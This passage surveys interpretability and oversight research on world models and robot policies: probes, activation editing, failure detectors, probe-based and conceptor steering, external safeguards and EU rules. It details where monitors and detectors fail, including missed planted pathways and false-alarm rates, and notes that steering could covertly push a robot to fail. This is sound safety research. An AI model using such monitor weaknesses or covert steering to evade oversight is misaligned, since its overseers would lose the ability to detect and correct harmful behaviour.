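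edit score = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the distance between the prediction and the correct output for the original state, and d_new is the distance between the prediction and the correct output for the edited state. The score is 1 for a perfect edit and −1 if the prediction still matches the original state.

They compared two ways of editing an activation. The first moves it just far enough for a linear probe to read the new state. The second replaces it with the output of an inverse map, a network that learns to produce a whole activation from a description of the state.

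| Environment | Probe accuracy (1 = perfect) | Edit score, probe | Edit score, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, normal rules | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Othello, pieces never flip | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.87 | −0.10 | 0.59 |

In the version of Othello without flipping, any given square always holds the same colour of piece, so the model never needs to represent colour separately from position. The probe is perfectly accurate only because the square determines the colour.

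In Rayworld, the probe recovered the discs' positions, but editing the activation along the probe's directions barely moved the discs in the next frame. The model seems to shift its recent frames and gradually turn them into the next one, without explicitly storing positions. The inverse map works because it writes a rough version of that next frame into the activation. If larger video models work the same way, researchers may be able to read an object's position from them but not find a representation of position to edit.

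Brodjian and colleagues partly changed this by training the model to be ready to draw the next frame from any viewpoint, which raised the probe's edit score from 0.21 to 0.55 in an eight-pixel version of Rayworld. Their scores measure only the next prediction, but they report that an edit can last through a longer sequence if they also rewrite the model's history. They cite earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a related requirement, that a model should predict the same futures whenever the true state is the same.

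### Whether video generators contain more than their frames show

People can watch the frames a video generator produces, but some parts of the model are harder to interpret. Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, learned from video without labelled actions. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), its controls are latent variables with consistent effects but no direct interpretation as physical actions. Someone has to try each control and watch the resulting frames to learn what it does.

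The frames may also leave out physical information that the model has computed. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in three video diffusion models, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX. They ran the models backwards, from real and simulated videos to noise, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes to tell possible events from impossible ones. The probes were 81% accurate on WAN, compared with 71% on a version of V-JEPA 2. The probes did no better than chance on the compressed video that WAN takes as input. The researchers conclude that the model itself computes physical plausibility, even though its videos can break physical laws.

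They then added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated videos. The probes had worked best on middle and later layers, but in WAN, noise in the early layers reduced plausibility the most. This fits the distinction between information that can be decoded and information that the model uses, although noise in an early layer also disrupts every layer after it. The researchers measured plausibility with their own probes, so they may have missed errors that a person would notice. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) likewise reports that physical variables are easiest to decode in the middle layers and harder towards the output.

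*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the apparent hidden knowledge. At every step, a diffusion model can estimate its finished output. A probe on the activations may outperform a simple readout of this estimate only because the activations hold the same information in a form that is easier to read. Ghorbani tested this in November on models that turn a sentence into a moving human figure, because the figure's joint positions determine its balance and how fast it falls. The table shows how much of the variance in the final motion each method predicted when one model was a fifth of the way through generating it.

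| What the prediction uses | Balance | Speed-up of a falling body |
|---|---|---|
| Physics formula applied to the estimate | 78% | 15% |
| Linear probe on one layer | 85% | 37% |
| Carefully tuned network on the estimate | 89% | 35% |
| The same, with the layer added | 89% | 43% |

The layer's advantage in predicting balance, seen in the first two rows, disappears once the estimate is read equally carefully, so it isn't evidence of hidden information. The layer does contain extra information about falling, which fades as the model continues. Ghorbani also re-examined WAN's compressed video and found that the size of local changes between frames was enough to pick the impossible video from a pair 78% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 81%, because choosing between two videos is easier than judging one alone, but the input evidently contains information that Esmati and colleagues'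 linear probes missed.

This is encouraging for people who want to monitor pictures. In the same model, Ghorbani checked whether the early estimate showed a body floating above the ground. This simple rule caught 59% of the motions that ended up floating, and 80% of its warnings were correct, which is about as good as a probe trained on the activations.

Most of this work uses probes for properties chosen in advance. Researchers have only recently begun to look for unlabelled features in such models. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026), for example, uses blocks of directions similar to those that others have applied to π0.5.

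### A shared tool for different world models

Comparing these models is laborious because researchers usually have to rewrite their analysis code for each one. In June 2026, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, presented WorldModelLens, an open-source tool that gives them a common interface. To add a model, a researcher supplies four functions:

- one that encodes an observation,
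- one that advances the state,
- one that provides the initial state, and
- one that samples a code.

The image, reward, continuation, actor and value heads are optional. DreamerV3 can use all of them, while I-JEPA, a relative of V-JEPA 2 for still images, uses none. Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and the surprise measure described above all work through the same interface.

The tool can also replay a recorded episode with an edited activation. A researcher could change the part of Dreamer's state that seems to represent a ball, let the model predict the next 45 frames, and compare them with the unedited frames. This would test whether that part of the state does represent the ball, and the actor's actions would show whether the edit also affects behaviour.

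So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the tool only on I-JEPA, which has no actions, no image decoder and no episodes to replay. They compared the image patches that received the most attention with those that mattered most for a prediction, and found almost no agreement in three of four layers. This shows that the tool can analyse a real model, but it doesn't test the features designed for world models. The team describes the software as an alpha version and plans studies of Dreamer, V-JEPA and NVIDIA's video model Cosmos. Some of the tool's existing connections to models rebuild the architecture without loading the published weights, so researchers would have to retrain those models before learning anything from them.

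## What each substitute for a vocabulary assumes

WorldModelLens lets researchers run the same analysis on many models, but they still have to express the result in terms a person understands. The studies described so far use six substitutes for a vocabulary.

| Substitute | What it can name | What it presupposes | How researchers checked it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed words | Anything with a word or short phrase | The model's internal directions match those of a text model | Swapping or removing a word's direction and watching the output | In G0.5, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk changed the side in 88% of plans that named one but redirected none of 35 reaches |
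| Images | Anything visible | The picture reflects how the model responds to real inputs | Comparing pictures with photos, or removing heads whose pictures show an object | Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photos but whose synthetic picture shows a doughnut |
| Board squares and physical quantities | Anything researchers can record and label | The researchers have thought of the right variable | Training a probe, then editing activations along its directions | In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues could read the discs' positions, but editing along the probe's directions barely moved the discs |
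| Learned dictionaries | Any direction that recurs in the activations, once someone labels it | Each activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions | Measuring reconstruction, and predicting a feature's activity from its description | On DINOv2, one dictionary that Chiaburu and colleagues tested reconstructed 92% of the variance but scored only 0.08 for interpretability |
| Behavioural events | Moments when a robot's movement changes, such as a grasp | Whatever matters to the policy changes the movement | Removing or amplifying features while the robot works | When Jin and colleagues removed features they had matched to one task, success fell about as much on another |
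| The model's own output head | Motor commands, or moves in a game | Earlier layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one | Comparing readings under different inputs, or letting each layer play | The action lens of Jiang and colleagues registered changed instructions, but the robots still mostly went for the original object |

Words, board squares and physical quantities already have names, so researchers who use them decide what they can find before they look. Pictures and dictionary features can more easily reveal something unexpected, but someone has to interpret them afterwards. Many studies combine substitutes, as Jin and colleagues did with dictionary features and events, and so rely on the assumptions of each.

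Four general problems lie behind many of these failures.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

Imagine a robot policy whose state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the cup is hot and −1 if it is cold, and the second is the cup's distance to the right in centimetres. The next layer calculates

movement = 0 × first number + 1 × second number

| Cup | State | Reading of a probe with weights (1, 0) | Arm moves right |
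|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, 3 cm away | (1, 3) | hot | 3 cm |
| Cold, 3 cm away | (−1, 3) | cold | 3 cm |
| Hot, 5 cm away | (1, 5) | hot | 5 cm |
| Cold, 5 cm away | (−1, 5) | cold | 5 cm |

The probe is always right, but the arm ignores the heat.

Trained models can also store information their task doesn't require, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found for linguistic properties. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on strings of brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. Similarly, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) decoded many variables from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but the probes' directions had no special influence on the network's computation.

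Part of a probe's direction may still affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and ranked them first by their alignment with the probe, then by their estimated effect on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for alignment.

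Better decodability can also go with better behaviour. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compared two world-action models, one of which followed instructions better. Probes on the image patches identified the requested object with 77.5% accuracy in that model and 51.5% in the other, which is barely better than guessing. Instructions with higher probe accuracy also tended to have higher success rates, although this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Jiang and colleagues' near-perfect probes used the instruction's own tokens instead, so where a probe is applied may matter as much as its accuracy.

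A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. The usual safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced for language models. Their probes assigned each word in a text to one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then calculated

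selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the network could learn almost any labelling, its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4), perhaps because it relied more on recognising individual words in the first layer.

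*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a related control for physical quantities, training a network on randomly shuffled labels. This network receives the true physical state instead of a world model's vectors, so the control can't show whether one model's vectors make memorising easier than another's.

Selectivity is disputed as a measure of a good probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it penalises memorisation for no good reason and favours probes too simple to find what a model has learned. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that other tests had suggested was the most selective reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, in which each word has a random label. The activations may identify each word, which would let a probe look up the word's label.

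*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring how much information activations add to a baseline, such as the word itself. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the baseline would include the requested object's name, so the activations would probably add nothing.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the property inside the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), for instance, removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model does at its main task.

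### Axes that behaviour doesn't determine

To change a property, researchers need to know which direction represents it, and two models can behave identically while using different directions. Suppose model A stores the heights of a gripper and a cup as z = (gripper, cup). Its next layer has the weights (1, −1), so its output is the gripper's height above the cup. Model B stores the same vector rotated by about 37 degrees:

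first number = 0.8 × gripper − 0.6 × cup
second number = 0.6 × gripper + 0.8 × cup

Its next layer compensates with the weights (1.4, −0.2).

| Gripper and cup | Model A's state | Model B's state | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm and 1 cm | (3, 1) | (1.8, 2.6) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 cm and 1 cm | (5, 1) | (3.4, 3.8) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 cm and 2 cm | (3, 2) | (1.2, 3.4) | 1 | 1 |

The outputs always agree because the two rotations cancel. If R is the rotation and W the next layer's original weights,

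(W · Rᵀ) · (R · z) = W · z

No test of the models' outputs can tell them apart, but only model A has a number that represents the gripper's height.

The same problem affects world models. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) considers an environment whose next state is, on average, A · z + B · a, where a is the action. It proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible model recovers the state only as y = Q · z, where Q is an unknown rotation or reflection. The model's prediction is then

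next y = Q · A · Qᵀ · y + Q · B · a

*DSReg* (2026) explains why some training objectives can't remove this ambiguity. If the true variables follow a standard Gaussian distribution, rotating them leaves the distribution unchanged, so an objective that depends only on the distribution has the same value after the rotation. Recovering individual variables requires a signal that changes under rotation, which DSReg gets from the dependencies between variables. Liu, Huang and Shi's proof used varied actions for a similar purpose.

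A rotation is harmless for many uses. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) points out that linear probes still work, as does planning with any objective that a rotation leaves unchanged. For example, the straight-line distance between the first two states in the table is 2 in both models. V-JEPA 2's planner adds up absolute differences instead, which gives 2 for model A and 2.8 for model B, so a rotation could change its choices.

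The ambiguity causes trouble when someone edits individual numbers. A researcher who wants to raise the gripper by 2 cm might add 2 to model B's first number, changing (1.8, 2.6) to (3.8, 2.6). In terms of heights, this edit puts the gripper at 4.6 cm and the cup at −0.2 cm, below the table. The researcher can see the mistake because the output rises by 2.8 instead of 2. The correct edit adds 2 × (0.8, 0.6).

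*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes this kind of check for robot policies. A researcher edits the activations so that a probe places a mug higher in the image, then checks whether the policy acts as it does when the mug really is higher.

### Edits that create unnatural states

An edit that puts a cup below the table gives the later layers a state they have never received as input, and they may respond through a mechanism they don't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. (This is not the team that injected activations into robots.) The network adds three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. The researchers added the average difference between the activations for classes A and B to an example of class B,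 as one might to steer a model.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit changes the answer to A, but only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. When the researchers moved the edited activation back into the range of natural class A activations, the answer no longer changed.

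They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, produce unnatural activations in real models. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what the later layers compute. But an edit that seems harmless in one context may change behaviour in another, and researchers can't test every context. The team reduced the problem with a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones with the same properties, but this doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids hidden pathways.

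Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which edits had succeeded for the wrong reason. The distance between an edited activation and natural ones didn't identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", under two common distance measures, an edit that succeeded for the wrong reason was farther from natural activations than a genuine success only 21–46% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

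A better test kept later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82–100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. In the three larger models, the figure was only 39–70% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

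In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits made with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. However, the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations, so it could have missed similar pathways in the unmodified models.

An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In the robot study by Grant and colleagues, removing a single feature made no difference for 28–92% of concept–task pairs, depending on the model. They think the policies spread each concept over several features, so a policy may use a feature even if removing it has no effect.

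### Concepts without a name

A readout can only return the items it contains. For example, a readout might have only two words, "cup" (1, 0, 0) and "hot" (0, 1, 0), while the policy also represents whether the cup is slipping from the gripper. The readout's result for slipping depends on the direction the policy uses to represent it.

| Direction for slipping | State for a slipping cup | Score for "cup" | Score for "hot" | Left over |
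|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | (0, 0, 0.8) |

In the first case, slipping appears only in the remainder, which a researcher would probably dismiss as noise. In the second, the cup seems fairly hot.

A sparse autoencoder could find the missing direction without a word for it, if slips are common enough in its training data. If slips make up one in 1,000 recorded moments, ignoring them in the first case adds only 0.001 to the average squared error, so training may use the available features for something else. Even in a large dictionary, few features may be used. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, only 3.1% of the 32,768 features that Jin and colleagues trained were ever active.

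Even if the dictionary has a feature for slipping, someone still has to recognise it. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can have many nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active at once, and still not match concepts that people understand. Their automatic labels also tended to be generic, partly because the captions leave out visual details. A label for slipping might therefore be no more specific than "cup" or "gripper".

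When grandmasters studied unlabelled chess positions, researchers could check what they had learned against AlphaZero's moves. Someone naming a feature in a robot policy from clips in which the feature is active has no similar way to check the name, and could easily choose one that is plausible but wrong.

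## What overseeing an agent that does not use language requires

Someone responsible for a robot needs to notice early when a task is going wrong, know what the robot is trying to do, correct it without causing new problems, and find out afterwards why an accident happened. They don't need a name for every feature in the robot's policy. A readout that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another. For example, a single number can indicate that a task is failing without showing which object the robot is about to pick up.

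### Noticing a failure early

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained failure detectors on the activations of OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. At each step, the detector takes a vector e from the policy's last layer, and a small network g turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The simpler of their two versions adds up the scores so far:

s_t = Σ g(e_k), summed over steps k = 1 to t

Training pushes the total up in failed episodes and down in successful ones, so it only requires a record of how each episode ended. The researchers set the alarm threshold at a level that, say, 90% of successful episodes never cross. About 10% of later successes should then cause a false alarm, if they resemble the earlier ones.

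On simulated tasks not in the training data, a failed episode got a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks. On three of the five benchmarks, new tasks also produced more false alarms than the threshold should have allowed.

A failure alarm is of little use if it comes after the robot has made its mistake. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted an alarm only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent, a moment Gemini identified from the videos. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains on each failed episode only up to that moment. The table compares the percentage of failures caught in time by VLA-TuG and by a version of SAFE trained on the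 same data, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 75.5 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation, new type of skill | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
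| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 44.5 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

Both detectors performed much worse on new tasks and barely better than chance on the real robot. The real-robot scores are noisy because each run had only 12 to 14 successful episodes for setting the threshold.

VLA-TuG can also set its threshold to meet two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the data can't support both, it returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs for most targets. In the remaining runs, the threshold always met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of runs and the detection target in 57–90%, depending on the targets.

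Other detectors use different signals. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It measures both how unusual the last layer's activations are and whether successive action chunks agree, because unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure and some failures begin in scenes that look normal. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) look for warning signs in a policy's internal representation of its actions.

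A probe can estimate how close the robot is to success instead of detecting failure. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a value that is 0 throughout a failed episode and rises towards 1 as a successful one nears its end. They tested the probes on pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so that the probes couldn't rely on either. A probe on π0.5 ranked the two moments correctly about 92% of the time.

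Models that never learned to control a robot also contain this information. On new tasks in the same benchmark, the best π0.5 probe accounted for 55% of the variance in the value, compared with 51% for both CLIP and DINOv2. Much of the evidence therefore seems to be visible in the camera image. On another benchmark, RobotWin, π0.5 probes did worse on new tasks than always predicting the average would have.

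Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to choose between movements. π0.5 generated 16 candidates, a simulator ran the beginning of each, and the selector combined the probe's score with the simulator's own reward. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, while choosing at random among the 16 gave 33.7%. The selector also received a signal from the simulator showing whether any of the movements had completed the task, so the probe may account for only part of the gain. The process took more than 20 times as long as running the policy normally, and a real kitchen can't be reset to try a movement again.

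### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If p is the share of tasks that fail, d the share of failures detected and f the share of successes that cause a false alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful tasks, which would be good performance on new tasks. The table shows what happens in 1,000 tasks with a reliable robot and with an unreliable one.

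| | 2% of tasks fail | 60% of tasks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 16 | 480 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 120 |
| False alarms | 98 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | 92% |

The best policies fail about 2% of the time on LIBERO's standard tasks, but the policy in the real-robot tests of Podolinsky and colleagues failed in 254 of 399 attempts, or 64%. A detector that seems trustworthy when failures are that common could give six false alarms for every real one on a robot that rarely fails. On that robot, catching every failure would increase the share of real alarms only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 62%.

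Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to guarantee that a minimum share of alarms are real. In simulation, that minimum was 58–71%. But about 58% of the episodes in that dataset were failures, so the lowest guarantee is no better than raising alarms at random would achieve. The true share of real alarms may be higher than the guarantee.

Whether 98 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. A robot that pauses for a second to take another picture loses little time, but a person called from another room for every alarm may soon start to ignore them.

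### Knowing what the robot is trying to do

A high success score from a probe doesn't mean the robot is doing what it was asked to do. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the image, one of their π0.5 probes scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of cases. Such a probe might give a high score to a robot that skilfully picks up the wrong object.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of OpenVLA to recognise statements such as "the bowl is on the plate", "the robot has grasped the bowl" and "the robot should move towards the plate". Accuracy was above 90% in most layers. While the robot works, a screen shows an observer the camera image beside the decoded statements and highlights any that have just changed. A separate symbolic reasoning program receives the same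 statements, so it could detect a contradiction, such as a bowl that is both on a plate and inside a drawer.

The high accuracy is less impressive than it seems. The probes learned from only five successful episodes of each of ten tasks, and in every task the robot moved one of two black bowls to a plate. The researchers removed statements that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time but didn't otherwise balance the data, so a probe that always answered "false" would be 95% accurate on a statement that was true 5% of the time.

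The statements about where the robot "should" move are also labels for the correct next step, which in a successful episode is the same as what the robot is trying to do. The two may differ in failed episodes, and Lu and colleagues tested none. Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the requested object almost perfectly even though the robots usually went for another one, so a screen like this could show the right target while the arm moves towards the wrong one. A written plan has a similar weakness, since Galaxea G0.5's arm rarely followed an edited plan.

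VLA-TuG gives a less detailed description. When it raises an alarm, it also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. On new simulated tasks, these predictions were up to 79% more accurate than always guessing the most common type, when every type counts equally. On new tasks with the real robot, the improvement was only 8%.

### Correcting the robot through its activations

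Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a linear probe both to monitor a policy and to correct it. If x is the average activation at one layer, the probe's reading is r = w · x + b. As long as the reading stays within a chosen range, the controller does nothing. If it rises above the maximum, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back:

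u = (r_max − r) · w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w is (3, 4), b is 0 and x is (2, 1), which gives a reading of 10. If the maximum is 5, the formula gives u = (−0.6, −0.8). The activation becomes (1.4, 0.2), and the reading becomes 5.

The researchers tested this on π0.5 in one simulated task and three tasks with a real arm. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted. "Neuron steering" is Häon and colleagues' method of setting groups of neurons to a fixed strength.

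| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Neuron steering | Probe and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle near the base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Pick up a full coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

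The correction added only about 1% to the time the policy needs to choose a movement. But these results come from 50 attempts per task on the real arm, and the researchers had fitted the probes to recordings of the unmodified policy doing the same tasks, so a new kitchen might need new recordings. In the last two tasks, they counted only whether the robot picked up the right object, not whether it finished the job. The formula guarantees only the probe's reading, and the robot still put a finger in the coffee in about a quarter of attempts. Buurmeijer and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee safety.

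Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, don't choose a behaviour in advance. They record a policy's activations in a few successful and failed attempts at a task and build a "conceptor" for each group. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. Along a direction with variance λ, it multiplies the activation by

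μ = λ / (λ + 1/a²)

where a is a setting. With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. COAST then combines the two conceptors to favour directions that vary in successes but not in failures. If both conceptors share the same directions, the combined multiplier for each one is

c = 1 / (1/μ_success + 1/(1 − μ_failure) − 1)

A direction with 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures gets 0.82, while one with 0.9 for both gets only 0.10. The policy continues with a mixture of the original activation h and the filtered one:

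h′ = (1 − β) · h + β · C · h

Here C is the combined matrix and β sets the strength of the correction. On LIBERO's long tasks, the best version raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 80%. This test used a partly trained π0.5 because the finished one rarely fails, so it doesn't show how much COAST would help a good policy. On a real robot arm with a standard π0.5, success rose by about 40 percentage points on average over three tasks, with 15 attempts at each.

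COAST needs both successes and failures to learn from, which is a drawback if one failure could injure someone. Conceptors from one task sometimes helped with another, but for closing a fridge, even the second-best borrowed conceptor reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points. Miao and colleagues warn that the same method could steer a robot towards failure, and that the change would be hard to detect from the robot's actions alone. They recommend recording which conceptors are in use and monitoring the robot's output.

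Both methods leave open how strongly to intervene as a task progresses. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adjust the strength at every step, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. If E is the difference between the desired and actual height or speed of the gripper, their simpler controller sets the strength to

α_t = 4 · E_t + 0.5 · (sum of E so far) + 1 · (E_t − E_{t−1})

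and limits it to between 0 and 20. A second controller learns by trial and error, with a separate version for each task. The table averages their results for OpenVLA over LIBERO's four suites. The aim was to raise the gripper's path in one experiment and speed up its movement in the other.

| Control | Height | Success | Speed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
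| Fixed strength of 20 | 75.6 cm | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| Simple controller | 79.1 cm | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 78.7 cm | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that their controllers steer the robot while preserving its success rate, but the robot's average height and speed hardly changed, so it may have kept succeeding because the controllers barely steered it. Averages can hide short changes, but the team's measures of time spent high up or moving fast also changed by no more than 2%. The evidence is better in a different simulated environment, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 49%.

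### Explaining an accident afterwards

A video can often show what went wrong, such as a gripper closing beside a mug. It may not show whether the policy misjudged the mug's position, was reaching for something else or was repeating a path from training. Lu and colleagues built a screen with a slider that lets people go back through a finished episode and see the decoded statements for each moment. They didn't test whether this helps people explain failures. Probes trained only on successes may also be least reliable just before an accident.

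To test an explanation with activation patching, investigators would need to replay the policy's computation from records of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's measured position. For a policy like π0.5, they would also need the random noise from which each movement started. If someone was steering the policy, they would need the steering settings as well. WorldModelLens is designed for this kind of replay in world models.

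Storing some activations would take little space. VLA-TuG's input, for example, is 6,144 numbers every 0.4 seconds, or about 110 megabytes an hour at two bytes per number. However, these numbers are averages over many positions, and averaging can remove the details that explain a movement. Investigators could instead recompute the activations if they had the full inputs, the noise and an exact copy of the policy.

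### Safeguards that don't look inside

A robot can also have safeguards that work regardless of what its policy computes. A controller can limit the arm's speed and force, a geometric check can reject movements outside a permitted area, and a person can press a stop button.

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared their method with a simple safeguard of this kind. π0.5 had to lift objects by no more than 10 cm in one test and by at least 20 cm in another. Directly limiting the commanded movement worked well in both, though the minimum height required a 4 cm safety margin because the arm can't rise far in a single step. They also tried generating 100 possible movements and choosing the one that best respected the limit. This worked in fewer than 10% of attempts and took almost seven times as long as running the policy normally.

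Such safeguards may well be enough for many present robots. A robot arm can injure someone only by moving, so limiting its movement addresses the danger whatever the cause. Engineers can test a force limit without knowing anything about the policy, and the limit works equally well on new tasks, where internal failure detectors are weakest. Many robots also do a narrow set of jobs in places where people can be kept away or the robot can safely stop.

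The case for relying only on external limits is weaker for a household robot. Putting a metal fork in a blender may not exceed any limit on force or position. An external camera system could recognise the fork, but it would intervene only if someone had thought to forbid the action. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil or supporting a person, and an earlier warning from an internal detector would leave time for a safer response. Internal detectors should still supplement the external limits, since current detectors miss many failures.

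### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid to understanding the output but doesn't require access to activations.

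Under the EU AI Act, a robot's AI counts as high-risk mainly if it performs a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A robot policy that relies entirely on a separate, conventional controller for safety may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. These rules do not yet apply to products such as machinery. The Act, as adopted in 2024, sets August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028 at the latest.

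The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the general requirement for emergency stops and adds rules for machines that act autonomously or continue to learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and area, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The regulation doesn't explicitly require these records to include a network's internal states, so a log of sensor readings and emergency stops might be enough, even if nobody could tell from it why the policy moved a robot's arm.
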